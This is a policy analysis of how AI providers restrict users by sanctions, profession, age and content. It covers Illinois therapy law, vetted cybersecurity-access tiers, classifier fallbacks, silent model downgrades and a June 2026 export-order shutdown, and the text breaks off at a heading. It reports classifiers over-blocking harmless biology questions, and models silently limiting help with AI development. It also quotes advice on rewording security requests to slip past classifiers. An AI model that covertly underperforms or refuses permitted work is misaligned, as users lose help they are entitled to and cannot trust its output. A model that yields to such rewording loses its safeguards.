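Fear of penalties explains much of the over-blocking, but it doesn't excuse Slack's account closures. Slack could have left the accounts open and blocked people only while they were in Iran, and two days after the closures it announced that it would. BitPay and ShapeShift got into legal trouble because they ignored evidence of where their users were. A company that checks a user's current location, and serves her again once she is back in Vancouver, is acting on that evidence. The fear is much more reasonable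 when it concerns company ownership, where even people who took legal advice have had to pay penalties.

Refusing people also carries some legal risk. A US civil rights statute from 1866 forbids refusing to contract with someone because of race, and in 1987 the Supreme Court read it to cover ancestry. A company could therefore face a lawsuit if it rejected customers because their names sounded Iranian. It would be much harder to sue a company that relied on IP addresses, even if most of the people it wrongly blocked were of Iranian descent.

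Licences can help, though GitHub waited almost a year and a half for one that covered Iran, and a small company may not have the lawyers or the patience to apply. General licences are more useful because nobody has to apply for them. General License D-2, which the US Treasury expanded in 2022 to support internet freedom in Iran, permits a range of online communication services, including automated translation. An American AI company that refuses every request from Iran may therefore be refusing some that the US government has tried to encourage.

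## Restrictions by profession

Unlike a sanctions list, which names people a provider must turn away, professional licensing identifies people who may do something that others may not. States publish many of their names, which might help a provider check a user's profession. Several licensing rules, however, depend on what the chatbot does, so for those the provider does not need to know who is using it.

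A licensing law reserves an activity, such as therapy, for qualified people. An impersonation law prohibits chatbots from posing as professionals. Under a vetting rule, a provider chooses to give a capability, such as help with testing computer systems by attacking them, only to professionals it has approved. Of the three, only vetting rules normally depend on the user's job.

### Therapy in Illinois

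The Illinois law of 2025 requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state, and a client's licence doesn't meet that requirement. If a licensed psychologist in Springfield asks a therapy app to treat her anxiety, she is the client and the software is conducting the session, so the app's maker risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

The user's profession matters when a therapist uses AI as an assistant. Illinois law allows licensed professionals to use AI for two kinds of support. "Administrative support" covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. "Supplementary support" covers tasks such as keeping client records, drafting therapy notes and finding referrals. If the therapist records or transcribes a session for supplementary support, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.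 The therapist may not let the AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or "detect emotions or mental states". The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts.

A therapist who pastes a client's words into an AI before a session may ask it to summarize them for her notes, but if she asks how depressed the client sounds, she is arguably letting the AI detect a mental state.

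These limits apply to the therapist. As the law is written, a company that sells only a note-writing tool probably has no duty to check its customers' licences. If an unlicensed life coach uses the tool to run what amounts to therapy, the coach has broken the law.

A company that wanted to check users' licences would find the definition hard to apply. The licence must come from Illinois, and the law firm HeplerBroom reads the Act as covering anyone who serves Illinois residents, wherever the provider is based. A therapist licensed only in Indiana who sees a Chicago client by video would therefore not qualify. The definition also covers nine kinds of licence and any other authorised professional "except for a physician", so it is unclear whether psychiatrists qualify.

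The law is also vague about what counts as therapy. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, but exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. A general-purpose assistant that calms a user after a panic attack may well improve her mental health without claiming to treat her. A court would have to decide whether a live conversation counts as self-help "materials". One therapy app avoided the question by leaving the state, as described earlier.

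Nevada and Utah also passed laws on this subject in 2025. Nevada barred companies from supplying AI programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, and from claiming that their AI can do it. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human. Neither law requires companies to find out their users' professions.

### Chatbots that claim to be professionals

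California's AB 489, also passed in 2025, prohibits AI products from using words or letters that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The features that New York's S9051B restricts for minors include claims of a professional relationship.

A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Patel, your cardiologist" breaks the California rule whatever the user's profession. The provider can therefore comply by changing what the chatbot tells everyone, without checking who its users are. It still has to decide when a fictional doctor counts as a claim to be a real one, because a lonely user who has talked to the same character for a month might be deceived, even though a novelist who asks for a doctor's dialogue is not.

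### What a licence number proves

A provider that wants to admit only professionals can start by checking public registers. Illinois, for example, lets anyone search for a licence holder online. American health workers can have a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number listed with its holder's name in a public federal register.

Registers of health professionals are public so that patients can check their doctors, but this also lets anyone copy a registration number. Someone who wants to pass as a nurse can look up a real one and enter her details. A provider that checks the register can confirm that the nurse exists and has a current licence, but not that the user is that nurse.

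Checking licence numbers adds little if most impostors copy real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 people who apply as nurses are nurses, and that 90 of the 100 impostors copy a real licence number. The provider then admits 990 people, of whom 91% are nurses, compared with 90% without the check. Now suppose it also asks for a passport and a selfie, and compares the passport with the name on the register. If only one impostor gets through, because he shares a nurse's name, about 99.9% of those admitted are nurses. But if one nurse in ten has married and changed her name, or has no valid document, the provider also turns away 90 nurses.

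Even if a user's details match a professional register perfectly, the check can fail if the register includes people who qualified by fraud. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 25 people over a scheme that sold more than 7,600 fake nursing diplomas. About 2,400 of the buyers later passed the national licensing exam.

A hospital email address does not prove that a user is a clinician, because receptionists have one too. Requiring one would also exclude a therapist in private practice who uses Gmail. A contract with the hospital is better, because the hospital checked its clinicians' licences before hiring them and can promise to give accounts only to them. The provider then depends on the hospital to keep that promise, much as it depends on a cloud company to screen customers for sanctions.

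OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that answers clinicians' questions from published research, is free to American health professionals and asks for their National Provider Identifier. In 2025 the company said that more than 40% of American physicians used it daily. Anyone can copy an identifier from a public website, but the check works reasonably well because an impostor gains only summaries of medical papers, many of which they could find themselves. The same check would not be an adequate safeguard for a tool that could be used to attack power stations.

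Many people who want that sort of tool have no licence to show. No American state licenses security researchers as it licenses nurses, and most research biologists have a degree and an employer but are not listed in a public register, so providers have had to invent their own tests.

### Vetted access for security work

When it launched its programme in February 2026, OpenAI explained the need for such tests in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or from someone planning to attack it, so OpenAI looks for evidence about the person making the request.

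OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a model's response can depend on who is asking. A user requested a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published weakness in React, which many websites use. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted user, the model provided the exploit but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specially approved customers, carried out that request and broke into a test server.

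In April 2026 Anthropic began by giving its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a closed list of organisations that secure critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this as time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. At launch the company said it had admitted its founding partners and more than 40 other organisations. When it released Mythos 5 in June, only Glasswing partners could use it, and after that month's export order the US government allowed a set of American partners to regain access first, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

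Professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Government ID, sometimes a selfie; an organisation's registration; a description of the security work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
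| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | The same, plus proof of a security programme or a record of testing | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | An in-depth review with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
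| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | The organisation, its security work and its intended use | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. OpenAI requires a further approval for its strongest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, which even Daybreak Red does not include. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a handful of customers had the model at first, and that researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Shao also reports that Google now uses a programme called Fairwind to give vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

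It is hard to tell how many people have been admitted. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a plan to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures don't show how many were actually admitted. Anthropic's programme page gives limits per organisation but no total.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports an OpenAI test in which the specialist model completed 95% of advanced security requests and the standard model completed 1.5%. A genuine professional without approval, limited to the standard model, would have lost nearly all of that help.

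Vetted accounts are also worth stealing, so providers protect them. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical key that cannot be copied, so a password obtained by theft or trickery is not enough. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 even its lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic also normally records vetted users' activity to look for abuse.

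### Awkward applicants

**A nurse who asks about lethal doses.** A night nurse finds a worrying prescription for a frail patient and asks a chatbot what dose of the painkiller would kill the patient. No licensing law stops the chatbot from answering, so a refusal would come from the provider's own caution. Approval under the security programmes wouldn't help her, because it leaves safeguards in other fields unchanged. A tool supplied by her hospital could reasonably treat her as a clinician. A consumer chatbot could check her licence, but that wouldn't show why she was asking. Nurses can be suicidal too, so relaxing the safeguards for anyone with a licence would make the chatbot less safe for them. The better response is probably to give her the safe dose range, the signs of overdose and whom to call about the prescription, none of which requires proof of profession.

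An independent security researcher in Leeds finds software flaws for bug bounties. She can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with her passport and a description of her work, and the company aims to answer in two days. Defense Access would let her confirm that a flaw is real. To develop exploits or attack systems as an intruder would, she would need Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals.

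She could form a company, but on her own she would not qualify for Anthropic's route for small testing firms, which requires at least two testers with recognised certificates. Another route is open to firms credited in public records with discovering a recent vulnerability. A one-woman company could qualify, though Anthropic does not guarantee approval. She would also have to attest to background checks, which would presumably cover only her. At OpenAI she could get Daybreak Blue but could not apply for Red. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, so she would get fewer refusals only on older or smaller models.

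**A student supervised by a licensed therapist.** A trainee counsellor in Chicago sees clients under supervision and wants to use AI to draft her notes. The Illinois Act allows "a licensed professional" to use AI this way but does not mention students. Her supervisor may be the one legally conducting the therapy, and could then use the tool but must take full responsibility for it. If the student is conducting it, the Act's permission does not cover her. The cautious approach is for the supervisor to hold the account and review each draft.

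A provider could not settle any of this by asking for a licence number. The student could enter her supervisor's number, with the supervisor's permission, and the register would confirm that it is valid. Her university email would show that she is a student, but not that she is supervised.

### Wrong refusals and bad insiders

OpenAI made the clearest recorded mistake. By August 2026 it had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, which it called "our error". It told those users to apply again under the current rules but did not promise to restore their access. OpenAI has not said whether the fault had approved people who should have failed verification, though that seems the most likely reason for removing them. Either way, some genuine professionals probably lost a tool they were using.

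OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals at the time, according to its help page. It now offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks that led to it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with better evidence. Neither company states on its programme pages what share of applicants it refuses, so outsiders cannot work out how often it wrongly refuses applicants.

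The programme pages also give no count of vetted accounts that were later misused. In August, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned stronger barriers to stop unauthorised users from joining. The plan suggests concern but does not show that any unauthorised users had joined.

A case from outside AI is good evidence that a genuine credential does not guarantee good intentions. In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. One had managed responses to such attacks for a security firm, and the other had negotiated with attackers on victims' behalf. Both would have answered questions about their security work convincingly. Vetting can establish who such people are, which helps to catch them afterwards, but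 only monitoring has much chance of detecting misuse as it happens.

### Who gets left out

Vetting tends to favour large institutions in rich countries. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testers need evidence such as an annual report with a section on cybersecurity, a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. Criminals attack hospitals as well as banks, but a district hospital with one overworked technician has none of this evidence, while a bank already has all of it.

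Geography adds to the problem. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page explains that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that a government could compel it to share access. That is a sensible worry, but an honest defender can do nothing about the country she works in. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, a token being a short piece of text. (Size does not always help. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.)

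OpenAI replies that it uses clear criteria and automated identity checks to avoid favouring some users over others. It wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June the company limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI applied the same principle to the government, objecting that such a process should not become the long-term default.

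This reply is only partly convincing. The identity check is fairly even-handed, at least where the programme operates, because any adult can take it. But OpenAI doesn't accept individual applicants for its higher tier and chooses which organisations get GPT-6 Cyber, so it does decide centrally who gets the strongest tools.

Both companies also offer subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people protecting essential services, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Subsidies help a hospital that cannot afford the tools, but not if it is in a region where the provider will not approve anybody.

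Anthropic's more promising answer is to share the model's results without sharing the model. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build similar products. A hospital technician needs repairs far more than exploits, so this could give him most of the benefit with little vetting. Even if he isn't a customer, he is safer when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in widely used software and he installs the update. Those updates won't fix flaws in the hospital's own patient database, which a local contractor wrote ten years ago, so someone would still need permission to scan it.

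## Reducing capability for users who remain unverified

A security researcher rejected by a vetting programme can still use the ordinary version of the chatbot, which refuses more of her requests. This is graded capability reduction, in which the provider offers a weaker service instead of denying access. Two different things can trigger it.

A provider may limit what a user can do because it is unsure who the user is or because of what the request contains. If OpenAI cannot tell whether an account holder is an adult, it gives them the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the limits apply whatever they ask. Some questions about viruses or hacking put to Claude Fable 5 go to a weaker model, whoever is asking. With a content limit, the provider can try to judge what a request asks for even when it cannot tell who sent it. When the Chicago insurer's automated job sends code to a model, for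 example, the provider cannot see the nationality of the engineer who wrote the code, but it can read the code.

### ChatGPT's version for teenagers

OpenAI listed most of the restricted content when it introduced age prediction in January. In August, it added homework tools, along with rules against encouraging emotional attachment. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares some of the other settings.

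| Part of the service | Adult version | Version for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Gore, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play | OpenAI's general rules | Reduced |
| Risky viral challenges, unhealthy dieting, extreme beauty standards | OpenAI's general rules | Reduced |
| Romantic language and hints that the chatbot has feelings | OpenAI's general rules | The model should avoid them |
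| Homework | Study Mode is optional | Reminders may steer the user from a quick answer to Study Mode |
| Advertisements | On the free plan and the Go subscription | None |
| Explicit search links in the Atlas browser | Some users can choose | Hidden by default |
| Connecting health data and medical records (US only) | Available | Available to eligible users |
| Learning, creating and asking questions | Available | Available |

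Maya, the 19-year-old whose coursework made her look younger, would keep most of ChatGPT. She might lose help with a violent scene for a writing class, and she might see a reminder to use Study Mode when she wanted a quick answer. She would also stop seeing advertisements, so OpenAI has a small financial reason to avoid mistaking adults on its free plan for children.

Users who have lost access to the adult version of OpenAI's service have to pass Persona's check to get it back. If they use an identity document, OpenAI lets them cover the document number first. They normally have no deadline for doing this.

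Real teenagers will eventually leave the under-18 version without applying. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic move to the adult version, with about a week's notice to the user and any linked parent. The company is introducing this gradually. If the system wrongly concludes that a 16-year-old is turning 18, he must verify his age to keep the protections, and his parents can't do it for him. This is odd, because "I'm under 18" is the only statement about age that New York's interim rules let an operator accept without proof. A 16-year-old who prefers the adult version can ignore the notice.

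The teenage version of ChatGPT would probably not satisfy New York's S9051B, if that law covers it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists saved memories among the features that a linked parent can manage, so teenagers evidently can have them. New York would bar the chatbot from using a minor's health information from an earlier session, so OpenAI would have to remove more from the teenage version.

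### How Fable 5 redirects a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why her company's login page accepts expired passwords. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to detect risky content, check her message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of her. They also check the answer as Fable writes it. If a classifier flags something, Fable stops and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

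According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus replies instead when a question to Fable 5 sets off a classifier. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model replied. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, in which case the original question may set off the classifier again. The user can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation.

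The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and a few tasks in building advanced language models. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Over the API, requests switch models automatically only if the developer has set up a fallback. Without one, the developer's software receives the standard HTTP success code, along with the reason the model stopped. If the insurer's programmers forgot to check that reason, their system might record a blocked code review as finished.

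Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless ones, through ambiguous ones such as searching software for flaws, to clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. A perfect classifier could start blocking at the ambiguous requests, but Anthropic's start earlier so that a small misjudgement is less likely to let a dangerous request through. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a little more than the user could already get, and with a wide margin that extra may be harmless. Fable 5 launched with the widest margin Anthropic had used.

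In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards, which led to the government's order. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block others. Blocking may not achieve much even against this technique, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests found could identify the same software flaws. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse, but Anthropic seems to have accepted more false alarms for little benefit.

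The evidence on Fable's safeguards as a whole is better. Anthropic reported at launch that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks an entire class of dangerous behaviour. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

### False alarms since launch

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, unsigned early test, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 in each of eight subjects.

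| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable blocked all 15 school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but if Fable blocked only 80% of school biology questions, it would block 15 in a row less than 4% of the time. The result also fits Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

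On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Fable can now usually answer questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable suitable for professional biology research. A similar change to the cybersecurity safeguards followed in September. Kelly, writing for a software vendor, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5.1 would interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often than Fable 5.

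These figures show an improvement, but none is a false-alarm rate, because they also count justified interventions. Anthropic has published a false-alarm rate for a different system, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation just after replying. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. Anthropic uses these flags to find misuse afterwards, not to block requests, so the 1% does not apply to the fallbacks.

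How much capability a fallback removes depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted, three times the share of ordinary sessions that are diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the difference in pass rates is only a rough measure of the lost capability.

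### When requests count against the user

Limits based on content are starting to depend on the user as well. For some of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs extra safety checks on requests that look risky. If an account has recently sent many such requests about security or biology, OpenAI may temporarily check all its requests. A security tester doing authorised work might then have to wait longer for help with an unrelated task, such as writing a speech. She may be able to retry with a faster, weaker model, but OpenAI says it will not switch her to another model without telling her.

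The consequences are harsher for developers who use OpenAI's most capable security models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer can lose access for up to seven days because of suspicious traffic, unless support restores it sooner. If the developer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's behaviour.

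Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and says the company is also factoring in "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. Two colleagues could therefore send the same question and get answers from different models. Using these signals should help customers with a long, harmless record, but new customers have no record, and because the document does not list the signals, they won't know what would make their accounts more trusted.

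### Downgrades without notice

In February 2026, OpenAI moved some programmers to a weaker model without telling them. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes a subscriber who noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and found GPT-5.2 named in the logs. The subscriber later reported that the problem had returned even after they completed an identity check. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's plan to notify users rerouted by its security checks and to link to its verification page.

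OpenAI seems to have kept that promise. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April the software displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. Vaughan also collected complaints about false alarms, including one from a user who was only reorganising the code for an interface. OpenAI's team told the user that the complaint would help tune the classifier. These sources show that some downgrades were silent and some were mistaken, but not how many people they affected.

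Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document published at launch on June 9, that the model would silently limit its help with developing advanced AI. Fable would still reply to such requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Fortune (2026) reported that these would be "not visible to the user" and that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

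The day after AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems and partly because it did not want to help foreign adversaries. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

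### Must providers tell users?

American law has no general rule requiring providers to announce every downgrade. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which might include charging for one model while quietly supplying a weaker one. A 2019 EU directive requires traders to inform consumers of changes to a digital service and lets consumers end the contract if a change harms them more than slightly, though a safeguard that has existed since launch may not count as a change.

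Publishing a policy is a poor substitute for telling users when it affects them, whatever the law requires. Anthropic's system card disclosed that Fable would restrict some requests, but a researcher who had read all 319 pages still could not have known whether Fable was restricting her requests. If her experiment failed, she might have abandoned a good idea because the model had helped her badly.

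A serious argument for secrecy is that a notice shows an attacker which requests the classifier blocks, so he can change the wording until one gets through. Anthropic discourages this in another way, by charging for some blocked requests. An attacker may need thousands of attempts and an ordinary user only a few, so even a small charge falls mostly on the attacker. However, a biologist whom the classifier has misjudged may also pay for a refusal. Anthropic limits these charges to the categories where it says false alarms are rarest.

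The company could also tell users when it has downgraded a request, without giving the exact reason. This gives attackers some information, but it lets everyone else check the answer, try another tool or complain. It seems providers should do at least this for paying customers.

### Is a reduced service proportionate?

Supporters of graded reduction argue that it is a proportionate response when a provider is unsure of a user's status, because it limits the damage from both kinds of mistake. A restricted user gets less access to capabilities that could do harm, and an entitled user keeps most of the service.

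The earlier formula shows when this is true. In it, *p* is the probability that a user is restricted, *L* is the harm from serving a restricted user in full, and *B* is the harm from refusing an entitled one. Suppose that reduced service causes a fraction *r* of *B* when the user is entitled and a fraction *s* of *L* when the user is restricted.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Full service | *pL* |
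| Reduced service | *psL* + (1 − *p*)*rB* |
| Refusal | (1 − *p*)*B* |

Reduced service is cheaper than full service when

*p* > *rB* / (*rB* + (1 − *s*)*L*)

and cheaper than refusal when

*p* < (1 − *r*)*B* / ((1 − *r*)*B* + *sL*)

If *L* is 99 times *B*, *r* is 20% and *s* is 5%, reduced service has the lowest expected loss for any user who is between about 0.2% and 14% likely to be restricted. At the invented service where 0.1% of users were restricted, each flagged user was 1.8% likely to be restricted, which is within that range. The provider could therefore give flagged users reduced service instead of blocking them all.

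But the provider also has a reason to limit more people. When its only alternative to full service was refusal, it left alone anyone it considered less than 1% likely to be ineligible. Now it restricts anyone above 0.2%, because less suspicion is needed to justify a smaller burden. Graded reduction can therefore treat each doubtful user more gently while affecting many more users entitled to full service.

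The best choice also depends heavily on *s*. If the reduced version still did half the harm, it would be best only between about 0.4% and 1.6%, and the provider would go back to refusing those flagged users.

Whether reducing capability limits a provider's legal exposure depends on what the law forbids. Under a law aimed at specific features, such as New York's, a provider can remove nearly all of its exposure by withholding those features from users who have not passed a check. Under an order that bars a class of people from any access, withholding features achieves nothing. The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it covered a Canadian using Fable 5 even if she only asked for a recipe. Anthropic could lawfully have given her Opus 4.8 for every request, but it would have had to know that she was a foreign national or switch everyone to Opus 4.8. Similarly, giving a sanctioned customer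 a free plan with half the features is still providing a service.

Some harms are easier than others to separate from useful capabilities. ChatGPT can refuse sexual role play and still help with algebra. The risk of emotional dependence is harder to remove because a chatbot's tone affects every reply. Common Sense Media found that teenagers can still make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, and doubts that rules about what it claims to be will cancel the effect. In biology, the same knowledge may be both useful and dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked all work on such toxins would also block research on similar drugs.

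Content limits are also easier to evade when the classifier considers users' stated purpose. Vaughan advises programmers to replace "Find vulnerabilities in the auth module" with a request to review its weaknesses "so we can fix them before release". This may spare an honest programmer a false alarm, but an attacker can type the same words, so to the extent that the advice works, the provider is relying on self-attestation again.

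Adults can lift ChatGPT's age restrictions with a document, if they have one and their account offers the check. A biology teacher whose questions set off Fable's classifier in June had no equivalent remedy, because proving her identity would not have changed the result. She could reword the question, accept an answer from Opus 4.8, or wait for Anthropic to improve the classifier, which took until August. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, but it could explain natural selection well, so its answer was much more useful to her than a refusal. Someone designing a new drug, however, might have subscribed specifically for Fable's greater capability.

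### The privacy price

Content limits spare users from proving who they are, but they require the provider to examine what users write. Anthropic requires all business traffic to Fable 5 and other models of its class to be kept for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's platform. It promises to log any human access to this data, to delete nearly all of it after 30 days and not to train new models on it. The stored conversations help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false alarms. A hospital might reasonably prefer to prove its identity once and keep its conversations private, but the retention rule also applies to Mythos 5, so vetted organisations that use it have to accept retention as well as vetting.

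Users can need more than a document to regain full service. Daybreak Blue, for example, requires a physical key and stricter account security. OpenAI can withdraw approval from users who turn off the security settings or no longer have a qualifying key registered, but they keep their accounts and chats.

An adult who won't show Persona her face or a document can keep using ChatGPT's teenage version, which is tolerable if she mostly wants help with her taxes. A retired virologist who wants Fable 5's full help would get Opus 5 instead, even if he offered his passport, because Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations.

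## Withdrawing a model from everyone

In June 2026, all of Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, regardless of what they asked it. Withdrawing a model globally is the least selective response available to a provider that cannot tell which of its users are restricted.

In a global withdrawal, every user loses the service, including those the rule allows to have it. Other events can look the same to a user. In an outage, the service stops for everyone, but nobody decided to stop it. In a safety recall, the provider intends to stop every user because the product is dangerous in anybody's hands. A provider that leaves one market, as OpenAI left Italy in 2023, continues to serve the others.

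The June shutdown partly resembled a recall, since the government was worried about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over it. But the order did not require Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from an American in Ohio, who lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish her from a Canadian living nearby.

### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

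At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to a customer's later complaint, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. That night it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

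On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as an American company in San Jose that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working in Canada. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform.

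Three days later Lutnick partly relented. A second letter, dated June 26 and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only. The exemption covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the named organisations at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

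For a few days, a Canadian engineer at one of the approved companies could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version Anthropic had made safer for the public.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Legion had filed its lawsuit only a week earlier and now had what it sought, so a court had little reason to rule on whether the order had been lawful. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, would get their access back.

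### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

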